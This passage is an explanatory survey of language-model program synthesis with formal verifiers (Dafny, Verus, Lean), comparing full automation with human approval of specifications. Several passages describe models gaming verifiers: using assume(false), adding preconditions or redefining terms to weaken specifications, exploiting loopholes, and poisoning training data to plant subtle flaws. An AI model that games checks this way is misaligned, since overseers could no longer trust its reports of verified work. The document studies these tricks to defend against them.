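# Human-in-the-loop and fully automated program synthesis with language models: safety of results against manual effort

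## Programs, specifications and proofs

Program synthesis is the automatic production of a program from a description of what the program should do. Its classical tools rarely got beyond short programs. Large language models can turn a few sentences of English into long programs, but with no guarantee that the programs behave as they should. Formal verification can supply that guarantee. Someone writes a specification, which states in a precise language what the program must do, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the program does it on every possible input. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, traces the idea to the 1960s and to computer scientists such as Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra. For decades the proofs required so much expert labour that few projects attempted them. Language models can now write the proofs,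 and often the specifications as well, so the whole process from English request to proved program can run without human review. Whether it should, and how much safety people gain from the effort of staying involved, depends partly on which steps of the process a proof covers.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four artifacts. The request, which the paper calls the documentation, describes in ordinary language what someone wants. The specification restates the request in a formal language, as a set of conditions on the program's inputs and outputs. The code is the program that runs. The proof is a formal argument that the code meets the specification.

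Sorting shows how a request can differ from a specification. The request might be "sort this list of numbers in non-decreasing order". *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by requiring that the output be a rearrangement of the input and that every element after the first be at least as large as the one before it. Few people would bother to mention the rearrangement requirement when making the request.

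A verifier is a program that checks whether the proof shows that the code meets the specification. The most relevant verifiers here are Dafny, Verus, Lean and Rocq. A verifier does not take the request as input, so it cannot check whether the specification matches the request. According to Lean's reference manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement anybody intended. A verified program is therefore one whose proof a verifier has accepted, whether or not the specification was the right one.

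### A worked example

One example of a request is "return the largest number in a non-empty list". Debian's file *maximum.dfy*, a copy of one of Dafny's own test cases, contains a program that does this. The version below changes some names and starts the loop one place later.

```
method Largest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  ensures m in a
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < |a| ==> a[k] <= m
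{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < |a|
    invariant 1 <= i <= |a|
    invariant m in a
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

Here `a` is the list, `|a|` its length, `a[0]` its first element, and `m` the result. The arrow `==>` means "implies".

The `requires` line is the precondition, which is what the code may assume about its input. Here, it is that the list has at least one element. The two `ensures` lines are postconditions, which the code must guarantee about its result. They state that the result is in the list and that no element of the list exceeds it. Koenig and Leino, in *Getting Started with Dafny*, describe this as a split of duties. The caller must make the precondition true, and the programmer may assume it and must establish the postconditions.

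Both postconditions are necessary, because with the first alone, a program that always returned `a[0]` would pass. Together they are also sufficient. Debian's file includes a short proof that any two numbers satisfying both postconditions for the same list are equal, so the specification allows exactly one answer for each list. The comment at the top of the file mistakenly calls the postconditions "preconditions", but Dafny accepts the file because it does not check comments.

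The code walks through the list and keeps the largest number so far in `m`. On the list 3, 7, 5, `m` starts at 3, changes to 7, and stays there. A person sees at once that this works, but a verifier has to cover lists of every length, so the number of passes through the loop isn't known in advance. The `invariant` lines handle this by giving loop invariants, which are statements that hold before the loop starts and after every pass. The three invariants here are that `i` stays between 1 and the length of the list, that `m` is in the list, and that `m` is at least as large as each of the first `i` elements.

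According to the Dafny guide, the verifier checks that an invariant holds on entry to the loop and that each pass through the loop preserves it. On entry, `m` equals `a[0]` and `i` equals 1. The precondition guarantees that `a[0]` exists, so `m` is in the list, and the only element examined so far is `a[0]`, which equals `m`.

For preservation, the verifier assumes that the invariants hold at the start of a pass and that `i` is less than the length. If `a[i]` is greater than `m`, then `a[i]` becomes the new `m`. It is in the list, and it is larger than every earlier element because the old `m` was at least as large as each of them. If `a[i]` is not greater than `m`, then `m` stays the same and is already at least as large as `a[i]`. In both cases, `m` is now at least as large as every element up to and including `a[i]`, and the invariants hold again after `i` increases by one.

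When the loop stops, `i` is no longer less than the length. The first invariant rules out anything greater, so `i` equals the length. Substituting the length for `i` in the third invariant gives exactly the second postcondition. The second invariant is identical to the first postcondition.

If the programmer had forgotten the line that increases `i`, the program could loop forever without violating any guarantee about its result, because it would never return one. Dafny therefore also requires a quantity that decreases on every pass and cannot fall below zero. Here it is the number of elements left to examine, which Dafny infers automatically.

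Without the invariants, Dafny rejects the program even though it is still correct, so a rejection is weak evidence of a bug. A 2025 post on the Dafny blog lists three possible reasons for a rejection: the specification is wrong, the code is wrong, or the verifier needs another hint. In the post's example, a loop finds the integer square root of `N` by incrementing `r`. The specification and code are both correct, but Dafny rejects the program until someone adds one invariant, `r*r <= N`.

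Language models usually work through such rejections in a verify-repair loop. In the experiments of Bursuc and colleagues, the model receives a specification with holes where the code and proof should go. It fills the holes, a script checks for known ways of cheating, and the verifier runs. If anything fails, the error messages go back to the model, which gets five attempts on most tasks. The script is needed because verifiers can be made to accept unproved claims. The guide to Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, describes an `assume` command that accepts a fact without proof. This is useful while a proof is unfinished, but after `assume(false)` the verifier will accept any claim, including that 2 + 2 is 5.

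### Who writes the steps of the proof

In the example, nobody wrote out the argument about the two cases. Dafny turns each check into a logical formula and sends it to Z3, an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver. The solver looks for values that would make the check fail, and if it can show that none exist, the check passes. Verus works the same way. The person or model supplies the specification, the invariants and an occasional intermediate fact, and the solver completes the proof.

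Dafny's verifier often needs no hints. When the developers of dafny-annotator, the tool described in the Dafny blog post, deleted every hint from 326 Dafny programs in public repositories and ran the verifier again, only 83 failed. Solvers do have well-known weaknesses, though. The Verus guide warns that they usually cannot carry out a proof by induction on their own, so someone has to write that part.

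Lean and Rocq (until recently called Coq) come from a different tradition, that of proof assistants. The user writes the code as a definition and the claim about it as a separate theorem with its own proof. For a program that finds the largest number in a list, the proof would probably use induction, showing that the claim holds for a list of one element and that it still holds when one more element is added. The user writes the proof as a series of commands called tactics, each of which advances the argument a little. According to the Rocq manual, the tactics gradually build a complete proof object, which a small core program called the kernel checks. A faulty tactic can waste time but cannot get a false theorem past the kernel, so users need to trust only the kernel.

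Tan describes the choice between the two traditions as a trade-off between automation and expressive power. More automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express. The traditions are not sharply divided, and Tan groups the language F* with Dafny and Verus, while Brun and colleagues group it with Lean and Rocq. But they do differ in the labour they require, from models as well as people. In *VerMCTS*, Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues had a 2024-era model write verified programs in both Dafny and Coq. Coq was substantially harder because the verifier did less and the proofs were longer.

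The steps of a proof must still be written out, but a person no longer has to write them. Kan and Kan (2026), in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, gave whole Coq lemmas to a general coding agent and let it choose its own approach. Without intervention from a Coq expert, the agent proved every lemma it was given, including all 318 in the reglang project, where earlier language-model provers had proved barely one in eight.

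### How a proof differs from a test

Most programmers check their work with tests, running the program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with what they expected. Suppose a different program for the largest number starts with `m` at 0 and then scans the whole list. It passes tests on the lists [3, 7, 5], [4] and [2, 2], but for [−5, −2] it returns 0, which is not in the list. Testing catches this error only if the tester thinks to try a list of negative numbers. Dafny catches it regardless, because the invariant "`m` is in the list" fails on entry to the loop.

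In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) describes three ways to check code against a specification. Tests cover finitely many inputs. Runtime checks evaluate the postconditions each time the program runs, so they would flag the list −5, −2 only when a user submitted it. Proofs cover all inputs before the program runs. Shellshock, a security hole in the Unix program Bash, is the standard example of what tests can miss. Bursuc and colleagues note that it survived for 25 years.

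A proof gives this coverage, but it depends wholly on the specification. As Brun and colleagues put it, a proof of correctness means "correct with respect to the specification". A test doesn't depend on the specification in this way, because its writer goes back to the request and works out by hand what the answer should be. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that success with the verifier and success on runtime tests measure different aspects of generated code. Tests also take few resources, so a system can run them before anyone attempts a proof, and some of the systems below do.

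### Where a person can step in

There are five points between request and finished program at which a person can intervene.

The earliest step is to clarify the request. "Find the largest number" could mean the number itself or its position in the list, and Koenig and Leino set finding the position as an exercise. In the list 3, 7, 7 the largest number is 7, but its position could be second or third. In Lahiri's example, "remove duplicates" could turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4, or into 1, 3, 4 if the person wanted every repeated number gone. A system can settle such questions without showing anyone a formula. TiCoder, an interactive tool that Lahiri describes, shows the user sample inputs with a proposed output and asks for a yes or a no.

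Next, a person can approve the specification, which in the example means reading the three lines that begin with `requires` and `ensures`. Lahiri argues that nothing can fully replace this step, since what the user meant exists only in the user's head. The specification must also keep the meaning that the person approved. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny*, Wesselink, Huizing and van de Wetering (2026) lock the specification after approval, along with every definition it relies on. If they locked only the text, a model could weaken the specification by redefining a word in it.

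A person can also edit the code, perhaps to make it faster or easier to prove correct. After any such edit, they must run the verifier again and often repair the proof.

Guiding the proof can be detailed work, such as supplying a missing invariant, or it can be closer to management. In one intervention that Wesselink and colleagues describe, the person tells the agent to stop working on unfinished proof obligations one by one and to look for a set of facts missing from all of them.

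The last step is deciding whether to accept the result. This depends mostly on the verifier's output, but someone may still want to search the proof for unproved assumptions or try the program on a few inputs.

Who acts at these points defines the three arrangements that the rest of the comparison is about.

- In a fully automatic pipeline, nobody steps in between the request and the verified program. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) presents a system of this kind, CodeNova, in which the model writes the specification and then writes code that must verify against it. Because no person has read that specification, the accompanying benchmark of 400 problems scores two things: whether the specification covers the requirement, and whether the code verifies.
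- In the second arrangement a person approves the specification, and may clarify the request on the way there, but leaves the code and the proof to the machine. Brandfonbrener and colleagues had this division in mind when they proposed that users attend to specifications and rely on the verifier for the rest.
- In the third, a person works on the code and the proof as well. The workflow of Wesselink and colleagues, which they applied to 37 algorithms with Anthropic's Claude models, is a current example, although their human supervisor mostly gives direction and leaves the writing to the agent. With dafny-annotator the person does far more, writing both specification and code, and the model only adds hints for the verifier.

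The second and third are both human-in-the-loop systems.

Many published systems cover only part of the process and do not fit neatly under any of these headings. Breen and colleagues' AxDafny, for example, starts from a formal specification supplied with the problem, and the model writes the code, invariants and termination arguments without human help. It verified 725 of the 782 problems in DafnyBench, a standard collection of Dafny problems. A system like this can be the automated part of the second arrangement, if a person approved the specification beforehand, or the second half of a fully automatic pipeline, if another model wrote it. Its success rate applies equally to both uses but does not measure whether the specifications were right.

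## The case for full automation

The argument for full automation is that a verifier checks the specification, code and proof in the same way regardless of who or what wrote them. A proof that a model found on its nineteenth guess is as valid as one that took an expert a month. If the verifier rejects every invalid proof, a bad guess only uses computing time, so the model can guess as many times as needed. On this view, human involvement adds delay but not soundness, because reading an accepted proof cannot make it more valid, and code that a person edits must still pass the same verifier.

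### Why guessing is safe

Repeated guessing is less safe with tests than with a sound verifier, because wrong programs can pass tests. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of producing a correct program and a chance *q* of producing a wrong program that passes the check, and the system stops at the first pass. Given enough attempts, it will almost certainly accept something. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is *q*/(*p* + *q*), however many attempts the system makes. On a hard problem where *p* is 1% and *q* is 4%, 80% of accepted programs are wrong. With a sound verifier, *q* is zero, so even a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts delivers only correct programs.

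But if the specification leaves out something the person wanted, programs that lack it count towards *q* again, and the loop will accept them whenever they are easier to find.

Retries are also cheap. VeriContest, a benchmark of 1,007 competitive-programming problems in Rust, was published in May 2026. In its proof task, a model must prove that the given code meets its specification. The best model at the time, GPT-5.5, proved 14% of the problems in a single attempt. In October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, gave a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The median proof took about six minutes and cost $0.92.

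The main run translated the Rust code and its specifications into Lean, ran a fixed sequence of tactics on each theorem, and left the rest to agents, which had up to three hours and 40 official checks per theorem. The agents proved all 1,325 theorems, and none needed more than seven checks. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The run took about 35 hours, with three agents working in parallel. A person spending five minutes to approve each proof would have added 110 hours of work without making any proof more certain, because Lean's kernel had already checked them all.

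Some of these numbers overstate how well the agents did. Lean accepted 71% of the proofs at the first official check, but the agents could run Lean on scratch copies as often as they liked between checks, so that figure leaves out most of their retries. The benchmark's Verus proofs had been public since May, and Opus 5.5 may have seen them in training. Nobody had published Lean proofs of these theorems, though, so memorization is less likely to explain the Lean result.

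### How the loop runs

AxDafny, which Breen and colleagues released in June 2026, is a good example of a complete loop. Suppose it starts with the `Largest` method from the worked example, which has its three specification lines and an empty body.

A model called the proposer receives the file and returns a full version, writing the code, invariants, assertions and termination arguments all at once. An assertion is a fact that Dafny must prove at one point in the program and may use from there on. The first draft might contain the right loop but lack the invariant that `m` is in the list.

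Two quick text checks run before Dafny does. One confirms that every original `requires` and `ensures` clause is still there, and the other searches for commands that switch off checking, such as `assume`. If either check fails, the offending lines go back to the proposer. The first check has a gap, at least as Breen and colleagues describe it. It allows extra clauses, because helper methods need their own specifications, so a model could add `requires |a| == 1` to `Largest` and solve a much easier problem. The scoring rules of their new benchmark forbid any change to the given specification, including this one.

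Dafny would then report that it could not prove `m in a` in the draft above, and give the line. It can sometimes add a counterexample, which is a set of concrete values for which the check fails. Here the values might describe a state that the loop never reaches, because without the invariant Dafny has almost no information about `m` after the loop ends. A capable proposer has to recognize such a counterexample as a sign of a missing invariant and leave the code alone.

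If Dafny accepts the file, another model reads it for tricks that the text search misses, such as a rewritten definition that makes a condition trivially true. If any check fails, the proposer tries again. It receives its full previous attempt, including its reasoning, the error messages, and a notebook of lessons from all earlier attempts. A separate model call rewrites the notebook after every round. The loop ends when a file passes every check or after 20 attempts.

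On DafnyBench, the model receives the code and specification and only restores the missing hints. The loop raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate there from 68.5% with one attempt to 92.7% (725 problems), with most of the gain in the first five rounds. Breen and colleagues also built a harder test from 250 competition problems, in which the model must write the code too. GPT-5.5 solved 29 of them with one attempt, while AxDafny solved 141, including 75% of the easy problems, 52% of the medium ones and 28% of the hard ones.

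That is a large improvement, but smaller than it would be if every problem had the same 11.6% chance of being solved on each attempt. In that case, 20 independent attempts would solve about 92% of the problems. AxDafny solved 56%, so the failures must be concentrated in problems that retrying rarely solves.

Breen and colleagues then compiled the verified programs to Python and ran them on the original competition tests. Of the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed. Another 83 ran out of time and six ran out of memory. None of the failures was a wrong answer. The specifications demanded correct results but did not limit running time, and the loop often settled on slow programs that were easy to prove. (Dafny's translation to Python is also slow, which accounts for some of the failures.)

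### What the loop should accept

The acceptance test in Lean needs similar care. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) tested general coding agents on 100 proof tasks from VeriSoftBench, which draws on real software repositories. Without special tools, Claude Code and Codex solved between 93 and 100 tasks under the benchmark's rules, but between 82 and 89 under a stricter rule that allows only Lean's three standard axioms. The results fell partly because lemmas already in the repositories can rest on unproved claims, and any proof that uses those lemmas depends on the same claims.

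Lwin also gives an example of weakening a specification by redefining a word in it. Lean's definition of `IsGreatest` requires an element to belong to a set and be at least as large as everything else in it. An agent could redefine it to require only membership, which would make a theorem about the largest element far easier to prove.

Lwin's remedy for cheating is more automation. The framework compares the statement with the original, checks for redefined names, lists the axioms behind the proof, and starts a fresh reviewing agent that cannot see how the first agent worked. Using it, Claude Code and Codex reached 100 tasks with every model Lwin paired them with. A program can look for most known cheats on a fixed specification, which weakens the obvious argument for having a person inspect the work of a model that cheats.

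### Searching and planning

A repair loop can waste effort by finishing a program before detecting an error at the beginning. Brandfonbrener and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with VerMCTS, which applies Monte Carlo tree search, a method used in game-playing programs. Each node of the tree is a partial program. The system picks a node, and the model extends it until there is enough for the verifier to check. The extended program becomes a new node if it passes; otherwise, the search moves elsewhere. The search divides its effort between branches that have done well and branches that it has hardly tried.

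The verifier's answer on a program fragment puts an upper bound on the fragment's value. Adding lines cannot rescue a fragment that has failed, but one that passes may still not lead to a program that verifies. Using this partial information, VerMCTS improved the average success rate by more than 30 percentage points over repeatedly sampling whole programs, with a budget of 5,000 generated tokens (pieces of words). Current agents get some of the same benefit without an explicit tree, because they can run the verifier on unfinished work at any point.

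Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *P³*, trace many failed repairs to the choice of program. Their running example is again finding the largest number in a non-empty list, this time in Lean. One program sets aside the first element, finds the largest of the rest, and returns the greater of the two. The proof by induction has the same structure as the program, and it only needs to assume that the program meets its specification on the shorter list.

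Another program goes through the list with a running maximum. It is shorter, and many programmers would prefer it, but it is harder to prove correct. The running maximum can change after each element, so a claim about one starting value may not apply at the next step. The proof needs a stronger statement that covers every starting value, and an agent cannot get that statement directly from the specification. If the agent writes this program first, it discovers the problem only when the proof fails, and must then find the stronger statement or start again.

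The agent in P³ therefore sketches the program and the proof together, compares several sketches, and picks the one it expects to need the least proof work. It repairs small errors in place, but returns to planning if the proof needs an invariant or lemma that the plan lacks. Across four models and three benchmarks, P³ solved 4.6 to 11.2 percentage points more tasks than the better of two simpler workflows. When Li and colleagues let the agent plan the program but not the proof, it did worse than P³ on all three benchmarks. They ran each configuration only once, so any single difference could be noise, but P³ beat the simpler workflows in all 12 comparisons. P³ thus automates a large part of what a verification expert contributes, which is choosing a program because it will be easy to prove correct.

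### Training a model against the verifier

Unlike repair, search and planning, reinforcement learning changes the model. The model makes many attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely. A verifier seems well suited to providing the reward because it is much harder to fool than a set of tests. Ma, Zhang and colleagues designed their October 2026 system, described in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, around two difficulties with this approach.

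A pass-or-fail verdict carries too little information. The training method scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same task. On hard tasks, all eight attempts in a group often fail and earn zero, so none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them.

Ma and colleagues give partial credit instead. Before an attempt starts, the system counts the facts the verifier must prove in five categories: postconditions, preconditions of any methods the program calls, safety conditions such as staying inside an array, loop invariants, and termination. A category with *N* facts to prove and *e* reported failures scores (*N* − *e*)/*N*, or zero if *e* is larger than *N*. The partial credit is a weighted average over the categories that the task involves. When the model writes both code and proof, postconditions have weight 1 and safety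 conditions 0.5. On a task with four postconditions and two safety conditions, an attempt that missed only one postcondition would get (1 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5, or about 0.83. The count stays fixed during the attempt so that a model can't raise its score by adding invariants that are just `true`.

The other difficulty is cheating, which training would reinforce if it paid. Ma and colleagues set the scores so that it never does:

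| Attempt | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete proof, specification unchanged | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Changed specification | −1 to 0 |
| No submission | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Their check on the specification demands an exact match, so it would catch the added precondition that AxDafny's text check lets through.

A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on part of DafnyBench and tested on the rest, with the method bodies removed so that it had to write both code and proof. Training with partial credit raised its success rate from 66.1% to 93.5%. Otherwise identical training with a pass-or-fail reward reached 71.0%, and training on finished reference proofs lowered the rate to 53.2%. On the easier task of restoring hints to existing code, partial credit made little difference (76.7% against 75.2%). This is consistent with partial credit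 helping most when every attempt in a group fails, since the untrained model already succeeded on two thirds of those tasks and most groups therefore contained some passes.

Part of the gain in code generation, 4.8 points, came from a second model that Ma and colleagues trained only to write proof hints. It rewrites the hints in every submission, and the better of the original and rewritten versions counts. For each run, they reported the checkpoint that did best on the test problems, so the absolute rates are probably a little high, but the comparison between rewards should still hold. The trained model also improved from 17.2% to 36.6% on a set of Verus problems, even though its training included neither Verus nor Rust.

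### What the benchmarks measured

The largest test of automatic code-and-proof writing is the vericoding benchmark, which Bursuc and colleagues published in September 2025. It contains 12,504 specifications: 3,029 in Dafny, 2,334 in Verus and 7,141 in Lean. The researchers took these from earlier verification benchmarks, ordinary coding problems and the documentation of mathematical libraries, and used language models to translate many of them between languages.

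Success rates were 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a problem as solved if any of nine models solved it. The best single model for each language reached 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively. A pipeline could reach the higher figures by running all nine models on every problem, since the verifier picks out the valid answers. Bursuc and colleagues also tried adding the plain-language description to the prompt for one group of problems. It made no significant difference, which suggests that the description helps little with the proof once the specification exists.

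The three rates cover different mixtures of problems, so they are a poor measure of the languages. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the languages more fairly, using 77 textbook algorithms, including balanced trees, shortest paths and maximum flow, for which experts wrote specifications with the same meaning in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash, with 15 rounds of repair, solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. To count as solved, a program had to pass the verifier and be judged by a model to use the requested algorithm. Without the second condition, the Dafny rate would have been 55.8%. Some of the rejected programs exploited loopholes in the verifier, and others met the specification with a simpler algorithm than the one requested.

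AlgoVeri also shows that a long retry loop is worth running only if the model is good enough to use the error messages. Gemini's success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over the 15 rounds, but the open model GPT-OSS-120B stopped improving after about three. With the same amount of computing, GPT-OSS-120B did just as well by starting afresh each time.

Results on VERINA, a benchmark of 189 Lean problems, show how fast the field has moved. Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested code, specifications and proofs separately. OpenAI's o3, the best general model, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems but proved only 4.9% in one attempt. A specialized prover reached 11.2%, and 64 rounds of refinement raised the best rate to 20.1%. The gap between code and proof persisted in *WybeCoder*, a March 2026 paper, where the share of VERINA problems with a program that passed the tests soon approached 100%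 while the share with a proof rose much more slowly.

By then specialized provers had solved nearly all of the proof task. Shanker (2025), in *Aristotle achieves SOTA 96.8% proof generation on VERINA*, announced that the prover of the AI company Harmonic had settled 183 of the 189 problems, proving 160 and disproving 23 by counterexample. In those 23, the benchmark's code did not meet its specification. At least two of VERINA's authors had reviewed every problem by hand, so the prover caught errors that careful reviewers had missed.

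The table compares early results with the newest ones. "Code and proof" means the model receives only the specification, and "proof" means it also receives the code.

| Benchmark | Model writes | Earlier result | Newest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Proof hints | 68% (2024) | 95.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 on held-out problems (Ma and colleagues) |
| VERINA | Proof | 4.9% (2025) | 96.8%, including disproofs (Shanker) |
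| VERINA | Code and proof | 25.4%, any of nine models (2025) | 77.2%, GPT-5.5 with P³ (Li and colleagues) |
| AlgoVeri in Lean | Code and proof | 7.8%, Gemini 3 Flash (early 2026) | 48.1%, Claude Opus 4.7 with P³ (Li and colleagues) |
| VeriContest | Proof | 14%, in Verus (May 2026) | 100%, in Lean (Serbanuta and colleagues) |

The differences across each row reflect both better models and more generous conditions. Li and colleagues allowed up to $30 and three hours per task, and on VERINA and AlgoVeri they also told the agent which algorithm or running time they expected. But a pipeline's owner can choose generous conditions too, so the newest column is the relevant one for judging what automation can now do. The programs in these benchmarks are mostly short and self-contained. On tasks that Li and colleagues drew from real software libraries, their best result was 22.2%.

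### Why success depends on the language

Dafny's lead in 2025 had several causes, and solver strength was probably a minor one. *miniF2F-Dafny* (2025) compared the built-in automation of Dafny and Lean on 244 competition mathematics problems. With no written proof, Dafny proved 95, and Lean's most powerful comparable tactic proved 79. The comparison carries over only loosely to programs, but the gap is far too small to explain Dafny's lead of 40% to 8%.

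A bigger cause is that Verus programs specify more about the machine. A Dafny program that adds up a list can use integers of any size, but the Verus version uses Rust's fixed-width integers, so its proof must also show that the total never overflows. Rust's rules about which part of a program may change a piece of memory add further work. These details make Verus proofs harder to write, but they also allow a verified Rust program to run efficiently without changes.

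A model's familiarity with the language also matters. Zhao and colleagues sorted Gemini's errors by type over the 15 rounds. In Dafny, Gemini fixed its syntax and type errors early and spent the remaining rounds on the proof. In Verus, a newer language with few published examples, these basic errors persisted to the end. In Lean, it often cited lemmas that do not exist. Bursuc and colleagues suggest that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and had seen little program verification in it.

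They also point out a mismatch between how people use Lean and how their experiment used it. A person writing a Lean proof sees the remaining goals after every step, whereas their models saw them five times per problem. Agents that can consult Lean freely do much better, as would be expected if this was a major handicap. With ordinary access to Lean's tools and no special planning, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 39% of AlgoVeri in Li and colleagues' tests, about the same share as Gemini 3 Flash had solved in Dafny. Models also improved over the same period, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the extra feedback. Either way, the 2025 ranking of languages is a weak guide to which one an automatic pipeline should use now. Lean's small kernel also becomes more attractive as machines take over the extra work of writing its proofs.

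### When the model writes the specification too

Every result in the table starts from a specification that somebody supplied. A pipeline that runs from request to verified program must write its own specification, and the argument about retries does not apply directly to that step because the verifier cannot compare the specification with the request. Tests can catch some specification errors if they include wrong outputs that a good specification should rule out, and VERINA and VeriContest both grade specifications this way.

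Few benchmarks cover specification, code and proof together. On VeriContest, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48% of problems in one attempt, and completed all three parts for 5%. With current agents and repeated attempts, the 5% figure would surely be much higher, given the gains on the proof task. CLEVER, a set of 161 Lean problems, also asks for all three parts. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three teams of agents on it, and the best completed up to 96.2% of the problems that had sound premises. That restriction excludes many problems, since the audit found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, all of which the benchmark's authors had accepted.

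## The case for a person who approves the specification

In the second arrangement, a person checks the specification against the request, and machines write the code and the proof. One argument for this division, from Lahiri, is that only the person who made the request knows what it meant. The other is that the specification is much shorter than the code and proof, so a person can read it carefully even if nobody reads the rest.

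In the small `Largest` method, the specification has three lines and the body has ten. If someone replaced the loop with a parallel algorithm that needed a hundred lines of proof, the specification would stay the same.

### Why the specification is the part to approve

In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann begins with how much work proofs used to take. In 2009, seL4, a small operating-system kernel, had 8,700 lines of C. Proving it correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day of work and 23 lines of proof for each line of code. For most software, the expected cost of bugs is lower than the cost of such a proof, and users bear much of the cost of bugs anyway, so few companies had a reason to pay for proofs.

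Kleppmann expected language models to take over the work of writing proofs, because a proof checker makes their mistakes harmless. People could then stop reading generated code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces. They would still have to check that the proved properties were the ones they cared about. Kleppmann accepts that reading and writing specifications takes expertise, but calls writing one "vastly easier and quicker than writing the proof by hand".

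That comparison is somewhat weaker now that models write so many of the proofs. How hard specifications are in themselves matters more, and Bertrand Meyer is less optimistic about that in *AI for software engineering* (2025). He treats prompting a model as a form of requirements engineering, which he ranks among the hardest parts of software engineering. The two views are compatible, because a specification could take far less work than a proof used to take and still be the hardest job left for a person.

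Models can help with this job too. Kleppmann imagines them translating between formal and natural language, and considers the risk of losing subtleties in translation manageable. But a person who reads only an English version of the specification has approved only that version, and the verifier will check the program against the formal text even where the two differ.

Leo de Moura, the creator of Lean, adds a security argument in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). An attacker who poisons a model's training data could make it write code with subtle flaws, and could study the tests to make sure they miss those flaws. A formal specification is a defence because it defines correct behaviour independently of the model that wrote the code. It is no longer independent if the same model also writes the specification and nobody reads it.

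In one of de Moura's examples, a model rewrites a library for encrypted connections. The specification requires that the running time never depend on the secret key. The new code passes every test, but one of its branches depends on some bits of the key, so an attacker could learn about those bits by timing the code. An attempt to prove the requirement would fail and expose the branch. The branch would not violate a specification that described only the library's outputs, so someone has to know that timing matters and include it in the specification.

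Formal conditions can be awkward to write, and de Moura suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification instead. The person and the model write this simple program together. The model then writes a fast one and proves that the two always give the same result. The developers of lean-zip, a compression library in Lean, planned to optimize it this way. For the task of finding the largest number in a list, the simple program could sort the list and return the last element. Anyone who can read code can check that without learning what `forall` and `==>` mean.

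A simple program may specify more than the person intended, though. If the task were to find the position of the largest number, the program would return one of the two positions of 7 in the list 3, 7, 7. The fast program would have to return the same position, even if nobody cared which one it was.

Trying to prove a property can also improve it. In the process de Moura describes, a designer states a property, a model writes it formally, and the model's proof attempt either succeeds or shows that the statement needs revision. This exposes specifications that are too strong but not those that are too weak, because a weaker specification is usually easier to prove.

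For some software, people other than the requester also have a say in the specification. De Moura asks who should decide what "correct" means for a medical device or a voting system, where the specification reflects values as well as technical requirements. Writing the specification formally lets outsiders see what someone decided, but it does not settle who should decide.

For zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique for showing that a statement is true without revealing anything else, *ZKP Security Tools and Verification* (2026) recommends that the people who define a protocol's purpose and the people who assess its security own the specification together. It also recommends that projects record which specifications a model generated separately from which formal proofs it generated. This is sensible because a kernel can check a generated proof, but a person has to read a generated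 specification to check that it says what was intended.

Better proof checkers strengthen the case for concentrating on specifications. In an October 2026 interview, *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, de Moura said that users can export Lean proofs and run them through different checkers, two of which are verified. That leaves people even less reason to reread a proof. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards* (2026), the interviewer, Ben Lorica, reports de Moura's view that the emphasis may shift towards specifying what software should do and reviewing whether the specification captures what people want. At Microsoft, AI already helps construct proofs for parts of SymCrypt, the company's cryptographic library, while experts remain responsible for the important specifications and assumptions.

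### Astrogator: a specification in near-English

Unlike experts, most people who ask a model for a program cannot read a formal specification. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents Astrogator, a system designed for these users. It works with Ansible, a language for setting up and managing computers. An Ansible program, or playbook, runs on one machine (the controller) and carries out tasks such as installing software or creating user accounts on others (the remote machines).

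Suppose a user asks to "move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt". The specification, which Councilman and colleagues call a formal query, is:

```
move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt"
  to remote "/home/user/data.txt"
```

This reads almost like the request, but it has a fixed grammar and a precise meaning. It also specifies that both locations are on the remote machine, which the request left open. A user who wanted to send a file from the controller can see the word `remote` and correct it. When Councilman and colleagues asked six models to copy a file from one path to another, meaning within the remote machine, all six wrote only programs that copied from the controller.

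The query must also avoid details that the user cannot judge. On Debian, a version of Linux, the Python library numpy comes in a package called `python3-numpy`. A user who didn't know this might approve a query with the wrong package name. The query therefore contains only `install numpy`, and a knowledge base supplies the right package for each operating system.

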